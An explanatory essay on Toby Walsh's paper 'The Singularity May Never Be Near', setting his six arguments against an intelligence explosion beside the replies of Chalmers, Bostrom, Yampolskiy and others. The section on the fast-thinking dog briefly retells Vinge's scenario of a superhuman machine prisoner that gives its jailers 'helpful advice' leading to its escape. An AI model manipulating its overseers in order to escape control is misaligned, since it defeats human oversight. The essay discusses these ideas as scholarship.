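# Toby Walsh's "The Singularity May Never Be Near": six arguments against runaway machine intelligence, and the replies

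## The paper, its author and what he meant by a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become able to improve their own intelligence, which then grows so fast that it soon far exceeds ours. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. In a short paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a career artificial intelligence researcher, gives six arguments against it: thinking faster is not the same as thinking better; human-level intelligence is not a special threshold; being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself; gains from improvement tend to shrink; intelligence may have limits; and some problems are too hard for any computer. Walsh expects machines to outdo people within 30 or 40 years, but doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence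 will follow.

### Walsh and the history of the paper

Walsh is Scientia Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, according to UNSW's *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*. He studied theoretical physics and mathematics at Cambridge and earned his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. Most of his technical work is on satisfiability and constraint programming. Solving a satisfiability problem means finding out whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. Constraint programming extends this to variables with other kinds of values, such as the starting times of a hundred jobs that must be scheduled so that no machine has to do two at once. The Australian Academy of Science's profile *Toby Walsh* credits him with algorithms that industry now uses for scheduling and vehicle routing.

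Known methods for solving satisfiability problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, but good rules of thumb solve many practical cases quickly. Walsh has studied where the hard cases occur since the 1990s, including in a 1994 paper, *The hardest random SAT problems*. His sixth argument, about computational complexity, draws on the same field.

The paper began as a talk. Walsh gave it on 13 February 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The schedule in *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists the talk as "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology and took part in the workshop. Conn (2016), writing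 for the institute in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, thought Walsh's talk was perhaps the most contested of the workshop and reported that audience members disagreed aloud during and after it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, spoke in the same session and answered all six arguments the following year in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017).

Walsh helped edit the volume of workshop papers, but his own paper is not in it, judging by the contents list on RankDBLP, a copy of a standard computer-science bibliography. He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 20 February 2016, a week after the talk. In July he presented it again in New York, at a workshop that appears in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. The AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it in autumn 2017.

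The two texts are nearly the same. In the magazine version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2017) added an abstract and cut the sentence in the third argument where he had said that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities. This popular belief has little support in neuroscience, and the argument does not depend on it. He kept the forecast of 30 or 40 years.

### Where the idea came from

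Walsh covers the history briefly. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam was referring to technology and human life in general, and did not mention machines that redesign themselves.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, introduced that machine. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it would design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Walsh ends his quotation from Good at the claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good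 had added the proviso, quoted in the Telling the Future newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Walsh's six arguments concern whether the explosion will happen, and he leaves control aside.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, made "singularity" the usual term for the idea. He wrote in 1993 that within thirty years we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, whose title Walsh's plays on. Kurzweil extended current trends to predict a singularity in about 2045.

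These writers did not all mean the same thing by a singularity. For Vinge, as Telling the Future explains, it was the point at which we would have to discard our old models of the world, because something cleverer than us would be shaping events. Superhuman machines might bring that about even if they arrived slowly. Walsh could therefore reject Good's intelligence explosion and still accept a singularity in Vinge's sense, which his own forecast partly supports.

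Walsh wrote the paper in response to a series of public warnings. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it would take off without us and keep redesigning itself "at an ever increasing rate". Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak followed with similar statements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also spoke at the Phoenix conference, had argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a take-off would threaten human existence. Walsh observed that the debate had gone on mostly outside mainstream AI research. He thought this was partly because many of the idea's proponents came from outside that mainstream, and partly because the idea was associated with life extension and transhumanism, the movement to transcend human biology by technology. He regretted this because he considered the question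 serious and, he conceded, not especially wild. Computing has followed exponential trends for decades. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, has held reasonably well since 1975, which by 2016 came to about twenty doublings, or a factor of more than a million.

### The definition

Walsh defines the technological singularity as the time when we build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself to improve its intelligence, and when that intelligence "starts to grow exponentially fast, quickly exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude". There is no singularity in his sense, however intelligent the machine, unless it can redesign itself, the redesigns add up to exponential growth, and that growth quickly takes it far past human intelligence.

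Four terms help to distinguish the conditions. *Recursive self-improvement* is a system's improvement of its own ability to make further improvements. A chess program that gets better at chess by playing itself a million times has improved at a task, but the improvement is recursive only if the program also gets better at making chess programs or at learning. *Runaway growth* is growth in capability that is at least exponential and is driven by the system's own improvements. Moore's law doesn't qualify, because human engineers produced that exponential growth. An *intelligence explosion*, Good's term, is the whole process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again. *Superhuman AI* is AI that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work, however long it took to reach that level.

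Recursive self-improvement need not produce runaway growth, since a system could keep redesigning itself but gain less each time. AI could also become superhuman without either, if human researchers do the improving. Most of Walsh's case depends on these distinctions.

The word "quickly" also matters, because exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by one per cent a year is growing exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double, and nobody would call that an explosion. Walsh doesn't give a doubling time that would count as quick, and there is none in the passages he quotes from his opponents, so two people could agree on a forecast curve and still disagree on whether it shows a singularity.

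### Two mathematical quibbles

Before he starts on the arguments, Walsh raises two objections to the vocabulary, which he calls quibbles. The first is that a technological singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. The function 1/(1−t) has a true singularity at t = 1, because its value grows without limit as t approaches 1 and is undefined at t = 1. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic. The exponential function 2^t has a finite value and a finite slope at every t. Many proponents of the singularity claim only exponential growth, so their curve never reaches infinity.

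| t | 1/(1−t) | 2^t | log₂ of 1/(1−t) | log₂ of 2^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 3.32 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.99 | 6.64 | 0.99 |
| 1 | no finite value | 2 | no finite value | 1 |
| 10 | curve has ended | 1,024 | curve has ended | 10 |
| 20 | curve has ended | 1,048,576 | curve has ended | 20 |

Exponential growth doubles at fixed intervals, here every time t rises by 1, while in the hyperbolic case each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbolic value reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875, and it doubles infinitely many times before t = 1. Hawking's "ever increasing rate" could describe either curve, since both keep getting steeper. No physical process reaches infinity, so a hyperbola could describe real machines only until some resource ran out.

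Walsh requires only exponential growth for a singularity, so his opponents have less to prove. If he succeeds in ruling out growth as fast as 2^t, he also rules out anything faster.

The second quibble is more fundamental. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. The last column of the table shows this, because the logarithm of 2^t grows linearly. Chess ratings are another example. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a player gains 100 points every year, his rating grows linearly, while his odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct. The phrase "orders of magnitude" in Walsh's definition has the same problem, because it makes sense only on a scale where one mind can have ten times the intelligence of another. IQ isn't such a scale, because it measures where a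 person stands relative to other people, and an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

A true mathematical singularity would still be a singularity on a logarithmic scale, as the fourth column shows, because the logarithm of 1/(1−t) also grows without limit as t approaches 1. Among the proponents' claims, the quibble therefore applies only to the weaker claim of exponential growth, which is the one most of them make. It also applies to some of Walsh's own arguments, which predict that each improvement will be smaller than the last and so must specify the scale on which improvements are measured.

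Without trying to solve the problem, Walsh supposes that intelligence can be measured and compared, and that a singularity means exponential growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". This is a fair starting point for discussion, though it leaves the choice of scale open. But in his later book *2062* (2018), from which Scroll.in published an extract, he wrote that no single, linear scale can measure human intelligence.

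### What Walsh grants and what he denies

The concession is explicit. Walsh writes that he is not predicting a failure to reach superhuman intelligence, and that like many of his colleagues he believes "we are just 30 or 40 years away from this event". Counting from 2016, that means between 2046 and 2056. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045. The sceptic and the enthusiast thus expected machines to pass us at much the same time, and their quarrel is over what happens next. (Walsh's later forecasts moved about; the *2062* extract has at least half a century before computers so much as match humans.)

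Walsh also sets aside older objections to AI in general, such as the nine that Alan Turing considered in his paper on machine intelligence, including the claims that machines cannot be conscious or creative. He notes that these would also count against a singularity, but he wants arguments specifically against runaway machine intelligence.

If runaway machine intelligence does not come, Walsh thinks we may have to program much of the superhuman intelligence "painfully ourselves", and that the effect on the economy and society may be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists suppose. He still calls for planning to begin at once, because even limited AI will change work and war. He had been a main author of an open letter on autonomous weapons the year before, and Conn reports that he ended the Phoenix talk by discussing weapons and job losses. He has since paid more attention to the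 larger dangers. In *Build God, then we'll talk*, a review of Walsh's book *God AI*, Browne (2026) finds him unwilling to be complacent about extinction. In September 2026, though, he still placed superintelligence "perhaps some distance away" in *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary for CNA.

How much Walsh denies is less clear, because his wording shifts within a few pages. The title says that the singularity "may never" be near. In the introduction he promises reasons why it "might not be close", which is a claim about timing. When he states his thesis, he refers to strong arguments "against the possibility" of a singularity, which taken literally would make it impossible. Four sentences later he suggests that there "will not be" runaway growth, and in the next sentence he calls a singularity "improbable". In the conclusion he writes that we "might never" witness one.

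Walsh seems best read as saying that a singularity is "improbable". Yampolskiy took him to mean that it "may happen but that it is unlikely". The weaker claim, that a singularity might not happen, leaves almost nothing to argue about. At the workshop, the physicist Max Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen and the audience was saying it might, and that these "are two perfectly consistent viewpoints".

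How much Walsh has to prove with his six arguments depends on whether he claims that a singularity is not inevitable or that it is improbable. In *2062* he disputed its supposed "inevitability", and one plausible way for the process to stall is enough for that. To show that a singularity is improbable, he needs reasons to think that a stall is the more likely outcome, and he attaches no probability to any of the six arguments.

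## The argument for an intelligence explosion and where Walsh attacks it

Walsh accepts that machines will probably overtake people, so his opponents have to explain why a machine that has passed us would keep improving itself, and why later improvements would not be much harder to find than earlier ones. I. J. Good gave the original argument in a single paragraph in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers divided it into premises in 2010, and in 2014 Nick Bostrom added an equation for how fast the machine's intelligence would grow.

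### Good: designing machines is an intellectual activity

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine that surpasses us at every intellectual activity would also be better than us at designing machines. An explosion also requires that it be able to design a machine better than itself, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why it could. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people can design a better machine. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

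Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959, and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". By 1965 Good thought that people would "more probably than not" build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but he was surer of the explosion, which he said would "unquestionably" follow (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Walsh expects such a machine to be built but doubts that it would lead to an explosion.

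Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to surpass everyone at AI research as well as everything else, so critics can't object that it might be a poor designer. They can only doubt that such a machine will exist. The argument is weaker where it relies on the word "better", which could mean only slightly better. Good's paragraph contains no estimate of how far each machine will surpass the one before, and without one we can't tell whether the result would be an explosion or a series of ever smaller steps.

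### Chalmers: from AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
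3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. If getting from AI to AI++ took forty years, it would therefore fit his argument, but it might not be quick enough for Walsh's definition of a singularity.

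Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which we should eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it too. Walsh does not dispute this.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because programmers have been able to improve almost every program ever written. He thinks that if a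 brain copy came first, it would help researchers find an extendible method.

The third premise restates Good's argument more strictly. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its maker, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers argues by mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every whole number by proving the first case and showing that each case leads to the next. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, it can make a system at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ could make, including AI₁. This system, AI₂, can make AI₃ in the same way, and enough of these steps lead to AI++.

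To make sure that repeated increases reach AI++, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

The induction assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and considers it the most promising place for an opponent to attack. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the last machine will be less than 22 per cent more intelligent than the first maker, however many generations follow. But the thesis only needs to hold for one type of system over a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred.

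Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability, which might be programming, that raises the capacity to create systems with more of the same ability. If programming ability explodes, abilities that go along with it, such as scientific reasoning, will explode too. This avoids the question of whether intelligence is a single thing, but it only partly answers Walsh's quibble about scales, because Chalmers's formal version still compares ratios of ability. He concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

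The induction gives no dates, so Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain. He relates this to the "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, either of which could explode without the other.

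He ends with a list of obstacles, which he sorts into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles* prevent any ability from amplifying itself. We might be near an upper limit of intelligence, we might not be clever enough to start the process, or returns might diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles* arise if the ability that explodes, such as programming, has little to do with the abilities we care about.
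- *Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters: disasters, shortages of resources, and a lack of will or a deliberate decision to stop.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but that motivation was the most likely reason one would not happen. He published several of Walsh's objections six years before Walsh did, while defending the argument that Walsh attacks.

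### Bostrom: effort divided by resistance

Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A set of reading-group notes on his book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his model as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whoever supplies it. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to improve the system further with a given amount of effort. The equation is true by definition, so whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how the two quantities change.

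Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. A machine near the human level would first attract money and researchers. Later it would reach the *crossover*, his term for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Google is an example in the notes of how far an ordinary organization is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

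He also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. Developers could buy much more hardware, the system could rapidly read what people have written, and one missing insight might make everything else work. He concluded that the transition would probably take anywhere from minutes to years, though he did not rule out decades or centuries. One participant in the reading group objected that developers were unlikely to reach human-level AI without having already used cheap hardware and the text of the internet. The objection looks stronger now that developers train language models on vast amounts of web text from the beginning.

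Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out what the equation implies. Write I for intelligence, and let the effort be αI + β, where αI is the system's contribution to its own improvement and β is the contribution of outside researchers. The crossover comes when αI exceeds β. With a constant recalcitrance k, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the growing effort only keeps pace with the growing difficulty, and intelligence ends up rising in a straight line. The opposite case is possible too. If the system does all its own research and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the result is hyperbolic growth, like that of 1/(1−t).

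One of Bostrom's worked examples has this hyperbolic shape. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), intelligence in the example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Bostrom's statement that the equations are "intended for illustration only". It also quotes his caveat that recalcitrance would not stay constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Benthall is therefore unfair when he writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. The reading-group notes make a related but stronger criticism. To get from the crossover to superintelligence within years, Bostrom needs recalcitrance not to grow much on the way,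 and the notes cite no page where he argues for that.

### Which premise each argument denies

Walsh did not arrange his six arguments as replies to particular premises, but each can be matched to one.

| Walsh's argument | Premise it denies | Role of the premise in the case for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Faster hardware makes a system more intelligent | Turns the speed explosion into an intelligence explosion |
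| Anthropocentric | Human-level intelligence is enough to set off the process | Fixes the starting point, and puts the crossover soon after human level |
| Meta-intelligence | A system that is better at intellectual tasks is also better at improving intelligence | Supports the proportionality thesis and the growth of optimization power |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation improves by about as large a fraction as the last | Supports the proportionality thesis and keeps recalcitrance low |
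| Limits of intelligence | There is room for many steps above the human level | Allows the generations to reach AI++ |
| Computational complexity | Better machines can solve the problems on which further progress depends | Keeps recalcitrance low and allows the generations to reach AI++ |

Walsh doesn't deny Chalmers's first premise in any of his six arguments. He accepts a version of the second, since he expects AI to surpass human intelligence, though perhaps only after people have done much of the programming. He mainly attacks the third premise and the idea that machines will do the improving.

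This makes his one quotation from Chalmers an odd choice. It comes from the defence of the second premise, where Chalmers writes that if we produce AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon after. The "we" refers to human researchers. Walsh does question whether they would succeed so soon, but he mainly answers that a system which learns to do a task well is not necessarily able to improve its own learning algorithm. That is true, but it doesn't contradict Chalmers's sentence. It would have been a relevant objection to the proportionality thesis, which Walsh never mentions.

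Walsh also doesn't discuss whether people will want to build such machines, though Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle. All six of Walsh's arguments are about whether runaway growth is possible or likely when a system's makers want it.

### Why an obstacle has to bind

The argument for an intelligence explosion needs every one of its premises, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it. The obstacles Walsh raises are also largely independent, so he can be wrong about most of them and still be right about the singularity. For example, returns might shrink long before machines come near any physical limit, and a machine might be bad at improving itself even when human researchers could still find plenty of improvements.

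Two of the six arguments only remove reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, whereas the other four, if correct, describe obstacles that could stop one. Even if thinking faster does not make a system more intelligent, better algorithms might. And even if the human level is not a tipping point, some other level could be, as Walsh admits.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four obstacles has an independent one in five chance of preventing an intelligence explosion. The probability that none of them prevents it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so four individually weak obstacles would together make a singularity less likely than not. But Walsh suggests that computational complexity may be one of the limits on intelligence. If we count those two obstacles as one, the probability rises to about 51 per cent. The result depends on how we divide the list, and much more on the one in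 five chance, which Walsh does not estimate.

That estimate should depend on whether an obstacle *binds*, meaning that it stops or slows the growth soon enough to keep machines from quickly becoming far more intelligent than humans. For example, a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would rule out Walsh's singularity, while a ceiling a million times higher would leave room for it.

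Benthall argues against Bostrom that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own program. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and models it with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. A system could compute the formula more accurately until its results were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better initial beliefs without evidence, and it can gather better evidence only by dealing with the outside world. These limits exist, but applying Bayes's rule exactly is impractical for most complicated problems, so real systems may have a lot of room to improve before they reach perfect accuracy. Benthall's stronger point is that hardware and data come from outside the system and may become steadily harder to obtain. He does not claim that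 his argument is decisive.

### The replies, and a later ally

Sceptics reject different parts of the singularity idea. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds three elements in careful accounts of a singularity: superintelligence, acceleration and a break in human history. Walsh accepts superhuman AI but disputes the acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts superintelligence and acceleration but sees no reason to think this step is more important than earlier ones in the history of complex systems.

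Yampolskiy disagrees with Walsh less than the title of his 2017 reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, suggests. In February 2015, about a year before Walsh's paper, he posted *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which gave evidence for and against an intelligence explosion. In the reply, he sets passages from that paper beside each of Walsh's six arguments, calls the two sets "almost identical", and then criticizes both. He also thanks Walsh for encouraging and supporting the work. A journal version of the reply followed in 2018.

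Yampolskiy claims too much when he calls the agreement a "successful replication" that gives additional weight to the shared conclusions. Both men cite Chalmers, who had already discussed limits and diminishing returns, so they did not reach their lists independently. The match is also loose in places. For example, Yampolskiy pairs the meta-intelligence argument with a passage that only summarizes Chalmers's induction and notes that it assumes the proportionality thesis.

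Yampolskiy shares the objections but leans towards a singularity. He points out that software, unlike people, can work without sleep, copy itself and edit its own code. He replies to most of the six arguments that the obstacle may not hold machines back, for example because the physical limits may be too far away to matter. He thinks the meta-intelligence objection is probably the strongest. His replies weaken Walsh's case, but in many of them he claims only that things could turn out either way, which is a better reason to be undecided than to expect an explosion.

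In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) judge Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". They draw their replies from Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Kaj Sotala, and direct them mainly at the arguments about speed, the human level and the limits of intelligence. They offer no separate answers to the arguments about meta-intelligence, diminishing returns and computational complexity, and refer readers to Yampolskiy. In their conclusion, they see little consensus about what will follow human-level AI, and call it a "distinct possibility" that AI will quickly surpass us within a few decades.

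Thorstad agrees with Walsh and goes further, writing that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Like Walsh, he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, and he attacks the assumptions about growth. He also gives some idea of what "quickly" would have to mean by noting that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

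Thorstad's first argument concerns the burden of proof. Proponents predict exponential or hyperbolic growth until machines are as far above us as we are above mice, and Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. He recalls a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to past population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead. The example is a good warning against extending a curve, but it doesn't settle how unusual the proponents' claim is. Moore's law kept up exponential growth for decades, though this required ever more research. Chalmers thinks proponents have to show that no obstacle will stop the process, but that opponents also have to identify one that will.

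## Does thinking faster make a system more intelligent?

Computers process signals much faster than brains do, and the gap has grown for decades. Some proponents of the singularity infer from this that machines will become more intelligent than people. Walsh replies in his first argument, the "fast thinking dog", that a faster system may only have the same thoughts sooner.

### The dog in Vinge and in Walsh

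Walsh took the dog example from Vernor Vinge, who expected a singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One of the jailers' days would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that also led to escape. Vinge called a mind that is human in every way except its speed *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* would take more than greater speed, and he used the dog to suggest how much more: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

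Vinge argued that a strongly superhuman mind would be as foreign to us as ours is to a dog. Walsh uses the same image to argue against the singularity. In 2016 he wrote, in response to people who expect Moore's law to produce intelligence, that a faster-thinking dog "is still unlikely to play chess". He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." The rest of Pinker's remark is about domed cities, jet-packs and other futures that people imagined and never got, which is a fair warning to forecasters but has nothing to do with speed.

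Walsh grants that faster computers have helped AI and will continue to help, but he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence depends on. He expands on this in the Scroll.in extract from *2062*, where he argues that a faster dog still couldn't talk, play chess or compose a sonnet, partly because it has no complex language. People, by contrast, spend years training their intuitions, adding to their common sense and learning to apply old ideas to new situations. Walsh adds in the extract that computer speeds may have levelled off, and that machines now process more data by doing many things at once.

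The dog is a good counterexample to the claim that speed always brings intelligence, but speed can still help a mind that can already do the task. A dog would never grasp chess, even in a thousand years, whereas a weak human player will usually find a better move in an hour than in ten seconds.

### Could a dog learn chess after all?

Yampolskiy questions the premise about dogs. He points out that people have taught animals to use signs and do simple arithmetic, and that people with learning disabilities have mastered complex tasks after longer training and different teaching. He thinks a dog might play a decent game of chess after thousands of years of training. He anticipates the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, and answers that some people who are missing most of their brain think almost normally. But those people still have part of a human brain, and using signs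 and doing simple arithmetic are much easier than playing chess. Yampolskiy says that Walsh's argument will remain speculation until someone simulates a digital dog and tries it, but his own reply is also speculation until then.

His other example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if it ran faster. Speed matters in the same way for any task with a deadline. If a program already contains a method for recognizing the words, a slow chip could eventually work through a recording. Extra speed lets the chip finish in time, but it doesn't supply the method, which is what the dog lacks. Yampolskiy also observes that most IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. The extra speed helps only with questions the person could have answered given more time.

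In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy was closer to Walsh's view. He wrote that better hardware mostly makes a system faster, and that a system needs new algorithms to become better at improving itself.

### A faster researcher

A better reply accepts what Walsh says about dogs but denies that a dog is the right comparison. The programs in Chalmers's speed explosion can already design computers as well as people can. Human researchers have improved computers and learning algorithms for about seventy years without any change to their brains. An equally capable program could make the same kind of progress without deeper insight, and if it ran a hundred times as fast, it would do a century of thinking in a year. Walsh can't object that such a program has no language or can't play chess, since he expects machines to reach this level.

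Walsh could rightly object that the program is only faster than a person, not more intelligent, but it might use the extra time to design a more intelligent program. A more serious difficulty is that research involves waiting as well as thinking. If a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, a researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast will speed up the project only about nine times, and even infinitely fast thinking would speed it up only ten times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

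Nick Bostrom has terms that help here. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists the three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes:

- A *speed superintelligence* thinks faster than humans.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

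To illustrate quality, Bostrom mentions animals that can't match human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". Walsh uses his example of the dog to make the same point, that speed does not close a gap in quality. They still disagree about whether human-level researchers with an advantage in speed or numbers could design a system of higher quality. Walsh does not address this in his first argument.

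### What experts have that novices lack

Sotala uses research on human experts to try to work out what quality consists of. He concludes that expertise is mostly a matter of having the right *mental representations*, the structures in memory that let someone see what a situation means and what to do about it. Novices typically deliberate carefully over every option, but often still do badly because they don't know which facts are relevant.

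One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed into a basement fire nobody had known about. At the time he could not explain his decision and put it down to extra-sensory perception, but the scene had failed to match the pattern of a kitchen fire that he had built up over years.

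This supports Walsh. A novice who thought ten times as fast would reach the wrong conclusion ten times sooner, and Sotala agrees that an AI system can't reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility. He also notes that adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory, the few things a person can keep in mind at once, because its size seems to depend on how the brain is organized.

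But Sotala also asks how people develop good representations, and here speed matters more. People acquire them through practice and feedback. Weather forecasters become good at their job because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and their judgement improves much less. A faster learner could therefore fit years of practice into less time, provided that the feedback comes just as fast.

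Sotala thinks faster thinking could often make a system more intelligent. Chess players learn more from published games than from playing opponents. They cover up a grandmaster's next move, try to predict it, and work out what they missed when they are wrong. People find this tiring and can do it only for limited periods, but a machine with enough computing power could study everything it observed in this way. Sotala concludes only that we can't rule out AI acquiring great abilities in a relatively short time. Still, he gives a reason to think that a machine could gain Walsh's "many years of experience" more quickly than a person.

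### Giving a language model more time

When Walsh wrote, nobody could try a version of his thought experiment on a general-purpose system. Developers can now give a language model more computation when it answers a question, without changing the model, which researchers call *test-time scaling*. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three methods in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. The model can write one long chain of reasoning, it can write many complete answers from which a program selects one, or a program can search through unfinished answers and extend the promising ones. The single long chain is closest to Walsh's faster dog. Many separate answers are more like a pack of dogs, and so closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

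Longer chains of reasoning help up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds, over a wide range of budgets, that each additional stretch of reasoning helps less, while 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost 16 times as much as 500. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy that first rises with length and then falls, as the model becomes unstable and starts to repeat itself. Shorter answers are more accurate on average, but this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes. One explanation is that a model that starts on the right path finishes quickly, while one that starts badly writes a great deal and never recovers. But some models do reach the right answer, check it, and wrongly change it.

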